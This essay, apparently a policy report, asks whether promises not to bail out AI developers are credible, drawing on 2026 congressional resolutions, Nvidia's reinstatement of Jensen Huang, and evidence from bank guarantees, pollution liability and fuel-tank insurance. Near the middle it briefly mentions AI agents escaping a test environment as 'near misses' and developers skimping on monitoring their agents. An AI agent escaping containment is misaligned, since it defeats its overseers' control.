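Members of Congress have begun to promise that there will be no rescue. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution with 11 other members on October 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The draft text by Casar (2026) opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and injections of public money for insolvent AI companies, or for financial companies that fail because of them. It calls for AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for public support to go to the people a crash would hurt.

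That division is sensible, because helping workers and pensioners doesn't encourage owners to take risks the way saving their company does. But the text is about companies that fail because of stress in the AI market, and doesn't mention any that fail because their model caused a disaster.

Senator Adam Schiff made a similar promise in a *Wall Street Journal* article that November. In his own summary, Schiff (2026) writes that "No AI company is too big to fail" and that Congress must make clear there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution.

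Time inconsistency makes these promises hard to believe. The House measure is non-binding, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* explains, and Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. A recorded vote would embarrass a member who later supported a rescue, but that embarrassment would probably matter little beside a financial crisis. A statute forbidding loans would be stronger, since Congress would have to repeal it during the emergency. But Congress can act quickly in an emergency, as it did in October 2008, when it took about two weeks to authorize $700 billion for the banks.

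Government ownership makes a refusal to rescue less believable. In July 2026, The Irish Times carried a *Financial Times* report, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government part of the company. Avcioglu values the stake at about $42.6 billion and reports that Altman wanted other leading developers to hand over stakes of the same size. The government had already acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

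Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that a government stake in a company gives the company reason to expect a rescue, because the government would be reluctant to let its own investment fail. In the worked example, the owners have $100 billion to lose, so a 5% stake would add at most $5 billion to the government's losses from a collapse. That is far less than the $300 billion of wider damage, but it would appear in the government's own accounts.

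Nationalization could keep an AI company's models running without rescuing its owners. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into public laboratories if they fail financially. The owners would lose their money if the government paid little or nothing for their shares, but a generous price would rescue them.

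### The Nvidia episode

In November 2026 the US government intervened at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, without spending public money. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive on November 12 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and the board at first turned down his offer to return. It reinstated him on November 23 after what it called "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*.

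Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that President Trump took credit, calling his intervention "very important", and that the shares rose by more than 31% that day. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) attributes his involvement partly to the falling stock market and partly to a fear that a Chinese company might hire Huang.

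Critics quickly called it a rescue. Common Dreams (2026) quotes former labor secretary Robert Reich, who said Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail", and an Axios reporter who called it a de facto bailout of the AI industry. *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last*, an *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times, also calls it a bailout. In The Korea Times' *Chips too big to fail* (2026), a columnist considers it more dangerous than the rescues of 2008 because the administration imposed its will on a company at no apparent cost to itself.

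This was closer to a personal sanction giving way because a company seems unable to do without its boss than to a rescue in the usual sense. Nvidia was not about to go bankrupt, and its lenders received no public money. The board had accepted Huang's resignation and refused to take him back, and the government helped to undo that within two weeks. Congressional investigations of Huang continued, so he had not escaped every consequence.

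The episode still makes a refusal to rescue harder to believe. The government acted over a fall in share prices, a far smaller emergency than the collapse of a company that hospitals depend on. It also acted without a vote in Congress, so a resolution against spending public money would not have stopped it. According to The American Conservative's *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, Trump later wrote that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse". Owners who read that would reasonably think a rescue more likely.

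*The Economist* concludes that other technology bosses who might need a rescue should make themselves indispensable. It suggests, not altogether seriously, that they base huge deals on handshakes and forbid any planning for a successor. That would be the personal equivalent of a company becoming too big to fail.

### Are AI developers as hard to replace as banks?

If customers of a failed developer could switch to another within days, the collapse would do little damage, and the government's refusal to rescue the developer would be believable even to people who don't trust its promises. In the worked example, the refusal becomes believable once the damage from a collapse falls below the $30 billion cost of a rescue.

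In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) thinks developers are already easy to replace. He describes technology companies as groups of talented people who put their skills to use elsewhere when a company fails. This nearly happened to OpenAI in 2023, when almost all its employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft after the board fired him. The day before Albergotti's article appeared, Sacks wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

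This is a good argument when one developer fails for ordinary business reasons. Switching to another company's model takes work, but customers don't keep their savings with an AI developer. A bank's failure can also frighten depositors into withdrawing money from other banks, whereas a developer's failure might well send new customers to its rivals.

The argument is weaker if several developers fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue in *Too Many to Fail* that when one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, but when many fail, there are too few buyers and the government steps in. An AI catastrophe could have a similar effect if the government had to shut down every model built the same way as the one that caused it. The five companies Sacks was counting on might then all lose their revenue at once.

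Developers also owe money to each other's suppliers, and those debts stay with the company when its employees leave. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals among AI companies and their suppliers and investors, backed by about $650 billion of debt. Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion in guarantees it could have to honor for others. If a large developer stopped paying for its data centers, the losses could reach lenders who had never dealt with it. The government might then want to protect those lenders even if it was willing to let the developer fail.

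Competition with China could also make the government reluctant to lose a leading developer. Albergotti includes this objection from the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that if winning the race is a matter of survival, public support is where the reasoning naturally ends up. The Nvidia episode supports Hashim to some extent. A year after Sacks said that other companies could replace a failed developer, the administration he had spoken for fought to keep one executive in his job. (Nvidia has far fewer close rivals than OpenAI does.)

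### Do investors expect a rescue?

Economists can estimate a bank's implicit guarantee by comparing the interest rate lenders charge it with how risky it is. Credit rating agencies also publish how much they raise a bank's rating for expected government support. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate or rating for a frontier AI developer, so there is no direct market evidence that investors expect these companies to be rescued.

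The prices that do exist for insuring debt against default suggest that lenders are worried, because lenders who were sure of a rescue would not pay so much. Horowitz cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out data centers to AI companies, cost 1,314 basis points, or about 13% of the debt each year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies roughly a one in five chance of default each year. The price of insuring the debt of Oracle, another supplier of data centers, reached a record.

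Those figures show that investors were not certain of a rescue, but investors may still have had some hope of one, and the price might have been even higher without it. The figures are also only for suppliers, and the government might let a supplier such as CoreWeave fail while saving a developer such as OpenAI. It might also repay the lenders to both.

Nvidia's 31% jump is also hard to interpret. Some investors may have concluded that the government would now protect AI companies, while others may have thought that Nvidia would make more money with Huang in charge. A better test would compare the bond prices of developers that have close ties to the government with those of similar companies that don't, if enough of them sold bonds. Even then, the result would mostly reflect the chance of ordinary financial failure, which is much higher in any year than the chance of a catastrophe, so it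 would be weak evidence of whether owners expect the government to save them after their model has killed people.

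## What bank guarantees and bank fines show

Banks get into trouble often enough for economists to measure how expecting a rescue changes their behavior, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI developers. To measure this, a researcher has to find something that changes a bank's chance of rescue without otherwise affecting how much risk it takes. Comparing rescued banks with others isn't enough, because rescues go to banks in trouble, and those banks would look riskier even if no banker had counted on help.

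### Rescues that depended on regional politics

Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, drew on German regional politics and central bank records on 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, 8% of the banks were in distress, meaning they would not have survived without support. About three-quarters of those received new capital, and the rest had to merge with another bank. The capital came from insurance funds that banking associations ran for their members, not from taxpayers, but local politicians often sat on the banks' boards.

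Whether a struggling bank got capital or had to merge depended partly on where it was. A rescue was about 5.5 percentage points less likely in a state election year, and more likely in states that had rescued many banks the year before. The chance of rescue also varied with the parties in the state government and with the local supervisors. Dam and Koetter used these differences to estimate each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, then tested whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often. The date of an election should have little to do with how risky a local bank's loans are, so this method removes much of the concern that a bank's risk affected its chance of rescue, rather than the reverse.

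Banks with a higher chance of rescue got into trouble more often. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points raised the yearly probability of distress by about 0.7 points. The probability of distress was 6.2% for a bank with a 38% chance of rescue (one standard deviation below the average) and 9.9% for one with an 89% chance (one standard deviation above). The version published the next year, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, has a slightly smaller gap, from 6.6% to 9.4%.

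Dam and Koetter's definition of distress is a weakness. They count a bank as distressed if it received capital or had to merge, so an association that gave capital to banks that would have recovered anyway would seem to have riskier members. They have to assume that this didn't happen. Their results for bad loans depend less on this assumption. They estimate that raising the chance of rescue from 38% to 89% adds about 2.8 percentage points to the share of a bank's loans that are in danger, which averages about 10%.

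Most of the effect comes from small cooperative banks, which belong to their depositors. Dam and Koetter found no effect among banks organized as public companies, but there were so few of these banks that they could easily have missed an effect.

### A guarantee that a court case ended

Until 2001, government guarantees protected Germany's public savings banks. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. The order applied to careful and reckless savings banks alike, and no banking crisis had prompted it, so a bank's riskiness can't explain why it lost its protection.

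*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) compared lending by 452 savings banks before and after the order, using the accounts of 87,702 business customers. It scored each customer's financial health, with higher scores for safer businesses. After the order, the average score was 7.7% higher and the average loan was 17.5% smaller. The banks had cut off their riskiest borrowers. The remaining customers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer. An earlier version of the study put that increase at 0.46 points, so this figure is less certain than the others.

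In the version published in 2014, none of these effects appeared at 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. This suggests that the savings banks did not become more cautious simply because of Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003. Interest rates on savings banks' bonds also rose right after the announcement, while rates on other banks' bonds did not, so lenders had evidently been relying on the guarantee.

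Gropp and colleagues also found that the savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most. Moral hazard would explain this, but banks that start far from the average often move back towards it anyway.

The savings banks lost their protection gradually. Until July 2005 they could still issue guaranteed debt, provided it came due by the end of 2015. For much of the period, then, their managers were responding to a loss of protection they knew was coming. Something similar may have happened when the EU introduced its rules for winding down failing banks. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* finds that banks that would likely have been rescued under the old arrangements reduced their risk more than other banks did.

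The same 2001 order seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that the savings banks partly owned. According to Hainz, an economist at Germany's ifo Institute, their credit ratings and franchise value fell, and they had to pay more to borrow. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014), Fischer, Hainz, Rocholl and Steffen report that the Landesbanken then lent to riskier borrowers, and that this shift was strongest at the banks that expected to lose the most franchise value. The Landesbanken had smaller future profits to protect and could still borrow under the guarantee for four more years.

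So removing a guarantee doesn't always make a company more careful. If a government wanted to end an AI developer's protection, giving the developer years of notice could be a mistake, because the developer could keep borrowing cheaply while its owners had less and less to lose.

### Who takes the extra risk?

A guarantee for one bank can also change how its competitors behave. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used credit ratings to estimate which banks in rich countries could expect a rescue, then measured how much of each bank's market belonged to protected competitors. A bank's own recklessness doesn't determine whether its competitors have guarantees, so this comparison also avoids the most obvious form of the reverse explanation, that recklessness leads to guarantees. The evidence is weaker than that from the German court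 case, because a country with a fragile banking system might have both more guarantees and more risk-taking.

Research on bank guarantees found that they strongly increased risk-taking by the protected banks' competitors, but found no evidence that the protected banks took more risk, except for publicly owned ones.

Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Banks without Parachutes*, explain how one bank's expectation of a rescue could lead its competitors to take more risk. The bank that expects a rescue expands and competes harder for deposits, so its competitors earn less on each deposit. They then take more risk because they have less future profit to protect.

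The exception for publicly owned banks fits the savings bank study, since local governments owned the savings banks. It fits Dam and Koetter's results less well, because the effect they found was larger when they left out savings banks. The studies measure different things. Dam and Koetter looked mainly at small banks that received capital from an industry fund, while Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel relied on credit ratings, which most small banks don't have. The evidence that guarantees increase risk somewhere in the banking system is therefore stronger than the evidence about which banks take the extra risk.

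The same thing could happen among AI developers. Suppose a competitor of the developer in the worked example has no hope of a rescue. It has $100 billion in collectable assets and $320 billion in franchise value. Its owners have $420 billion to lose, so they choose the full safety program, which is worth buying for anyone with at least $400 billion at stake. Now suppose a protected developer uses cheap loans to cut its prices, which reduces the competitor's franchise value by 10%. The competitor's owners then have only $388 billion to lose, so they switch to the basic program, and their yearly chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

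### What banks did after receiving public money

In the autumn of 2008 the American government began buying shares in banks to strengthen them, and the program eventually supported more than 700 firms. In *Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) study how this affected the banks' later decisions. They compared banks whose applications the government approved with banks it turned down. Both groups had wanted the money, which makes them more alike than banks that applied and banks that never did. They also used data on individual mortgages and corporate loans to allow for differences in who was asking each bank for credit.

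The approved banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. In the final version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014), most of the shift was within the same class of asset. Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, but the requirement depends on broad categories of asset, so a bank could replace safe mortgages with risky ones without needing more capital. The approved banks therefore looked safer by the regulators' ratios while their share prices became more volatile and their risk of default rose. Their average beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009.

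The gap between approved and rejected banks may have other causes. The banks that the government turned down were short of capital and may have had to become more cautious, which would widen the gap even if the approved banks had changed nothing. New capital also lets a bank take risks it previously lacked the capital to take, whether or not it expects another rescue. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of a rescue than about the effects of expecting one.

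It also left out the largest banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out, and an important AI developer would most resemble those banks. The article describes a later study by Del Viva and co-authors that covers 1980 to 2014 and also finds that rescued banks took more risk.

How the approved banks took their extra risk matters for AI, whatever their reason. For example, a regulator might require a developer to test whether its model can help with biological weapons. A developer that expected a rescue could pass that test and still save money on security or on monitoring its own agents, if nobody checked those.

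### Can sanctions offset an expected rescue?

Dam and Koetter also tested whether sanctions make banks respond less to an expected rescue, which nobody had done before as far as they knew in 2011. German supervisors had intervened 1,210 times in their sample, at healthy banks as well as distressed ones. If sanctions reduce moral hazard, a high chance of rescue should be less strongly linked to distress at the banks that were sanctioned.

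| Type of sanction | Number from 1995 to 2006 | Weaker link between expected rescue and distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, such as a formal letter of disapproval | 925 | No clear effect |
| Restrictions, such as a ban on new loans or deposits | 240 | No clear effect |
| Measures against managers, such as rejecting an appointment or limiting a manager's duties | 35 | Yes |
| Fines on the bank or its managers | 10 | Yes, but the evidence is weaker |

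Dam and Koetter estimate that measures against managers reduced the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points and that fines reduced it by about 0.45 points, both substantial relative to the average probability of 8%. They conclude that supervisors can reduce moral hazard with harsh enough measures, but that the warnings supervisors mostly relied on did not reduce it.

This is close to the question that matters for AI developers, but the evidence is thin. Supervisors imposed only ten fines in 12 years, seven of them on healthy banks, so one or two unusual cases could change the result. For many banks in the sample, the effect of fines is too small to distinguish from chance. The results also depend on how Dam and Koetter define risk. Fines still appear to help when they use bad loans or a bank's cushion against losses, but measures against managers have a clear effect only on distress.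 The estimated effect of fines on the cushion is nearly three times the average cushion, which is hard to believe.

Supervisors also chose which banks to punish. They might have disciplined managers mainly where they had found a problem they knew how to fix, in which case those banks would have recovered faster anyway. Warnings may work better than the table suggests because, as Dam and Koetter acknowledge, a bank that behaves well after a warning looks just like a bank that never needed one.

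The result is at least consistent with the worked example, in which a large enough yearly fine leads the developer to keep its basic program even when a rescue is likely. Dam and Koetter count the German fines but don't use their size, so their study can't show how large a fine has to be.

There is more evidence on sanctions alone. American bank regulators can issue formal orders that require a bank to correct unsafe practices. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas studied such orders between 2000 and 2010 in *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior* (2017) and found that the banks afterwards held less risky assets and had a smaller share of bad loans, but no more capital. Part of the fall in bad loans might have happened without the orders, since regulators often step in when loans have already gone bad and the bank is about to write them off.

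### Fines for misconduct

The largest penalties after 2008 were for misconduct, such as laundering money or rigging interest rates, not for taking too much financial risk. A bank can stop rigging rates and keep making reckless loans, or the reverse, so evidence that penalties reduce one is not evidence that they reduce the other.

*Financial penalties and bank performance* (Köster and Pelster, 2017) examined 671 penalties on 68 listed banks around the world between 2007 and 2014. Banks that paid more had lower profits before tax but not after tax, because they could deduct some of the payments from their taxable income. Banks' share prices tended to rise when a penalty was announced. Investors may have been relieved that the case was over, or they may have thought the misconduct had earned the bank more than the penalty cost. Only the second explanation would mean the fines were too small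 to deter.

Several large banks settled with prosecutors and later had to settle again. UBS signed an agreement with the US Justice Department in December 2012 over rigging interest rates. In May 2015 the department canceled the agreement because of the bank's later conduct in currency trading, and UBS pleaded guilty and paid $203 million. JPMorgan reached criminal settlements in 2014, 2015 and 2020, each for a different kind of misconduct. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the department's significant corporate criminal settlements were with companies that had settled before.

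These cases are weaker evidence against fines than they seem. Much of the trading behind JPMorgan's 2020 settlement took place before the bank had paid the penalties for its earlier offenses, so the settlement doesn't necessarily show that the bank reoffended after being fined. Some misconduct will also occur every year at a bank with hundreds of thousands of employees, and to know whether fines work, we would need to know how much there would have been without them. UBS is a clearer example of failure, because the department found that it had misled currency customers after signing the 2012 agreement.

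Regulators limited Wells Fargo's growth as well as fining it. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade it to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. A limit on growth costs the owners money every year, whether or not they expect a rescue, and the bank can end it by fixing the problem. A regulator could similarly limit an AI developer's computing power until the developer adopts the full safety program. The Wells Fargo case can't show how well a growth limit works, because the bank was also changing its management and paying large fines.

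None of these misconduct cases separates banks that expected a rescue from banks that did not. The largest banks paid the biggest fines and were also the most likely to get government help, so it is hard to tell whether expecting help made the fines less effective.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The German studies are good evidence that owners and managers take more risk when they expect someone else to cover the losses. If the developer in the worked example reacted as strongly as Dam and Koetter's banks, a rise in the chance of rescue from 38% to 89% would increase its risk of disaster by about 60%. A yearly risk of 0.5% would become 0.8%, which would add $3 billion a year to the expected harm. But there are several reasons not to treat that as a forecast.

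Banks lend mostly money they have borrowed from depositors and other lenders, and a bank that loses their confidence can collapse in days. Guarantees therefore matter to banks all the time, and the savings bank results may exaggerate how much a guarantee would affect an AI developer that borrows little.

The harm also falls on different people first. When a bank makes bad loans, it loses its own money, and its owners can be ruined without a lawsuit. A developer whose model helped someone release a pathogen might still be financially sound afterwards. Its owners would lose money only if courts, customers or the government made them, and that would depend on overcoming problems of proof that don't arise when a bank's loans go bad.

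Bad loans are also much more common than disasters on the scale of the worked example. Dam and Koetter had 2,443 cases of distress to study. If the basic program halves the developer's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, we would need about 4,700 years of operation with the program and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Five developers would take nearly 1,900 years to produce that record. Researchers could instead study near misses, such as agents that escape a test environment, but they would first have to show that the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes.

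Supervision also matters. Auditors, the central bank and a financial regulator watched German banks, and the regulator could reject a manager or stop a bank from lending before it collapsed. The American AI statutes don't provide for such close supervision, and without regular inspections a regulator might not know which developer to fine until after an accident.

The best evidence comes from banks small enough that the government could let them fail. The average savings bank had €1.8 billion in assets. Gropp and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because investors might expect the government to rescue a very large bank even after it had lost its formal guarantee. Investors might also expect a rescue of a leading AI developer, so a law against rescuing it might change its behavior much less than the 2001 order changed the behavior of the savings banks.

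## What pollution, drilling and fuel tanks show

Polluting companies resemble AI developers more closely than banks do, because toxic waste, spilled oil and leaking gasoline mostly harm people outside the company. Many polluters are also too small to pay for their worst accidents, and there have been enough accidents for economists to study.

### A court ruling that shielded parent companies

Superfund, the American law on toxic waste sites, makes the companies that owned or operated a site pay to clean it up, even if they weren't careless. A cleanup costs $43 million on average. The company that ran the site is often a subsidiary, and if it can't pay, a court may have to decide whether its parent company owes the rest.

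Before 1998, whether a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it had the power to. In others, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that ordinary oversight, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, does not make a parent liable. A parent is still liable if it runs the polluting plant itself.

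The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference to measure how protection affects pollution. It found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, compared with plants elsewhere.

Akey and Appel's 2018 draft has evidence against two possible explanations for the rise in emissions: that the plants were producing more, and that companies had moved dirty work to them from other plants. Output and employment barely changed, and plants in the other regions behaved much the same whether or not they had a sister plant in a newly protected region. Abatement, meaning work that reduces waste at its source, did fall. Plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes for this purpose, though they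 improved operating practices, such as record-keeping, as often as before.

The increase in emissions was concentrated at subsidiaries closer to insolvency and at companies whose parents were short of money. Plants with no parent company showed no increase. If a regional recession or a change in local attitudes had caused the rise, it would probably have affected those plants too.

The evidence on emissions has a statistical weakness. About 85% of the observations are zeros, because most plants release nothing into the ground. To keep the zeros, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure and took the logarithm. On that scale, going from nothing to one pound counts as much as going from 10,000 pounds to 20,000. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the main comparisons on the same data with a method that can handle zeros, and estimated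 a fall of about 5% instead of an increase. The margin of error runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 25%, so the new estimate neither confirms the original result nor rules it out.

Cohn and colleagues did not retest the results on abatement. Those results avoid this problem because a plant either reported a change or did not. So there is fairly good evidence that companies did less to prevent pollution once their parent companies had protection, and weaker evidence that more pollution followed.

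A ruling like this could change what the developer in the worked example does. Suppose it put its dangerous system in a subsidiary with $50 billion in assets and kept the other $50 billion in the parent company. The basic safety program is worth buying only when the owners stand to lose at least $80 billion, so they would buy it only if victims could also collect from the parent.

### Making Texas drillers show that they could pay

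Texas went in the opposite direction in 2001, making it harder for oil and gas producers to leave others with the bill. A new law required them to post a bond or arrange similar cover for environmental damage. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't. The insurer charges more, or refuses to issue the bond, if the producer has a poor safety record or little money.

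Judson Boomhower compared how small and large drillers responded. According to a 2019 summary by the American Economic Association, many small drillers cut production, those with the worst environmental records left the industry, and production shifted to larger companies that followed the rules. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations did not change. An earlier version of the study estimated that about 6% of producers left immediately, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed produced about 4% less oil on average.

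The large drillers make a useful comparison because they worked in the same state, under the same inspectors and at the same oil prices. They could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so under the theory of judgment-proof companies, the law should hardly affect them.

Some small companies may have left only because they could not raise the money for a bond, even though their wells were safe and profitable. That would be a drawback of the policy. But if companies left mainly because they were short of cash, it is not obvious why the worst polluters would have left first.

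The required bonds were small, at $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. A serious blowout could cost far more. Much of the effect may therefore have come from insurers refusing to back careless drillers, and less from the money the bonds set aside.

### Public funds for leaking fuel tanks

Gas stations provide the closest test of a public backstop. They keep fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Cleaning up a large leak can easily cost more than a small station's future profits are worth, so in the late 1980s federal rules began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay. Most needed either $1 million of private insurance or a place in a state fund that offered similar coverage.

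Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989, and almost every owner joined. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new fiberglass tank and an old steel one, so owners couldn't lower it by preventing leaks.

By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan's voters opposed a higher tax, so the legislature closed the fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners had to buy private insurance.

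Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10% to 20%. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but saved its owner premiums worth more than $5,300 over 30 years.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states between 1990 and 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The table shows average yearly leaks per 100 facilities, most of which were gas stations.

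| State | Cover from July 1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | Public fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | Public fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 3.95 leaks per 100 facilities and Illinois's by only 2.42. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference of 1.53, which is 23% of Michigan's original rate, to private insurance. Over eight years, that comes to about 3,200 avoided leaks, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up.

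This calculation assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate may have had further to fall. If it would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks. With Indiana's percentage, the estimate is about 1,600. Both are still large effects for a change in how owners paid for insurance.

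Several other things could have produced the difference:

- **Hidden leaks.** Reporting a leak now raised an owner's premium, so owners in Michigan might have reported fewer. Yin and colleagues doubt it. Inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, buyers tested a site before paying for it, and the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day.
- **Closures.** More than half of all facilities closed during the period, which reduces leaks whatever the insurance. But Michigan and Illinois lost almost exactly the same share. The leak rate also fell more in Michigan at the facilities that remained open.
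- **Older tanks.** The median tank in Michigan was 14 years old in 1990, compared with 11 in Illinois. Michigan therefore had more bad tanks to get rid of, which might have helped its rate to fall. On the other hand, analysts in Michigan were predicting more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998, so the state was not expecting the problem to go away.
- **Missing records.** The installation date is missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. This makes the figures for facilities that stayed open less reliable than the totals in the table.

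The main limitation is that only one state, Michigan, switched policy. Even with data on many tanks, anything else specific to Michigan after 1995 could have contributed to the result.

Some of the benefit may also have come from owners acting sooner than they otherwise would have. Federal rules gave owners of old tanks until December 1998 to protect the tanks against corrosion. Illinois lost many facilities abruptly in 1999, after the exemption had ended. Michigan had no such drop, apparently because most owners of old tanks had already closed or upgraded them. Any leaks that owners prevented by acting early would still be a real gain.

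The study compares flat-fee public protection with risk-priced private protection. Both paid for cleanups, so the study cannot show how owners with no protection would have behaved. Many would have been judgment-proof and might have taken even less care. The public funds did harm because they removed the link between an owner's risk and what the owner paid.

The funds could have restored part of that link by refusing to pay owners who had ignored the federal safety standards. Officials were reluctant, and one at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". Refusing to pay would have left gasoline in the ground. For the same reason, it is hard to refuse to rescue a company.

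A private insurer could refuse to cover a tank before it leaked, when the insurer had little to lose by refusing. In 1997 one insurer would not cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks at any price. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work for fuel tanks where other penalties do not. Fines after a leak don't deter small companies that can escape them through bankruptcy, and owners ignore safety requirements that regulators don't enforce.

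Insurers could set these prices because they knew a lot about corrosion and saw thousands of leaks a year. They have no comparable record of AI disasters.

### Strict liability and toxic spills

The laws in Texas and Michigan made companies arrange in advance how they would pay for an accident. Strict liability only makes companies owe the money afterward, and the evidence on whether strict liability reduces spills is mixed.

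Most American states have their own versions of the Superfund law. The number of states imposing strict liability on polluters rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of spills in states with and without strict liability. For halogenated solvents, a group of industrial chemicals, strict liability appeared to make no difference. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of spills in states with strict liability, and those states also had more small manufacturers.

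Overall, states that adopted strict liability had more spills both before and after they adopted it, probably because states with serious spills are more inclined to pass tough laws. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), Alberini and Austin estimated each state's choice of law together with the law's effects, and found that strict liability made spills less severe. The effect appeared only when they estimated the two together, so the finding depends on whether they modeled the states' choices correctly.

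The two papers also measure different things: the first counts spills, and the second measures their severity. Strict liability could lead large companies to prevent their worst accidents while small companies continue to have many minor ones.

Both papers discuss the possibility that strict liability moves dangerous work to companies with little to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired a small company, Life Sciences Products, to make the pesticide Kepone. Two former Allied employees owned it. The plant discharged Kepone into the James River, and its fumes irritated the eyes of workers at a nearby business. Regulators fined the small company $3.8 million, which it never paid. By then, Alberini and Austin report, it was worth $32. (Allied did not escape entirely. A federal judge fined it $13.2 million in 1976, but for pollution from its own operations.)

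Alberini and Austin could not observe many of these transfers directly because spill records seldom identify the company, so they inferred the role of small firms from the mix of businesses in each state. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) counted companies instead. According to *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016), they estimated that laws making it easier for workers to sue over exposure to dangerous chemicals increased the number of small companies in hazardous industries by about 20%. They acknowledged that other legal changes in the same period might explain part of the increase.

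Marchand's own study, a graduate essay, found higher toxic emissions where states had capped punitive damages, which supports deterrence. It also found lower emissions where states had restricted the rule that lets victims collect the whole award from any one responsible company. This second result is harder to interpret, but the rule may encourage victims to sue only the richest company, which leaves the others with less to fear. However, states may have changed these rules for reasons related to pollution, the same problem that distorted Alberini and Austin's first comparison.

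### A laboratory test

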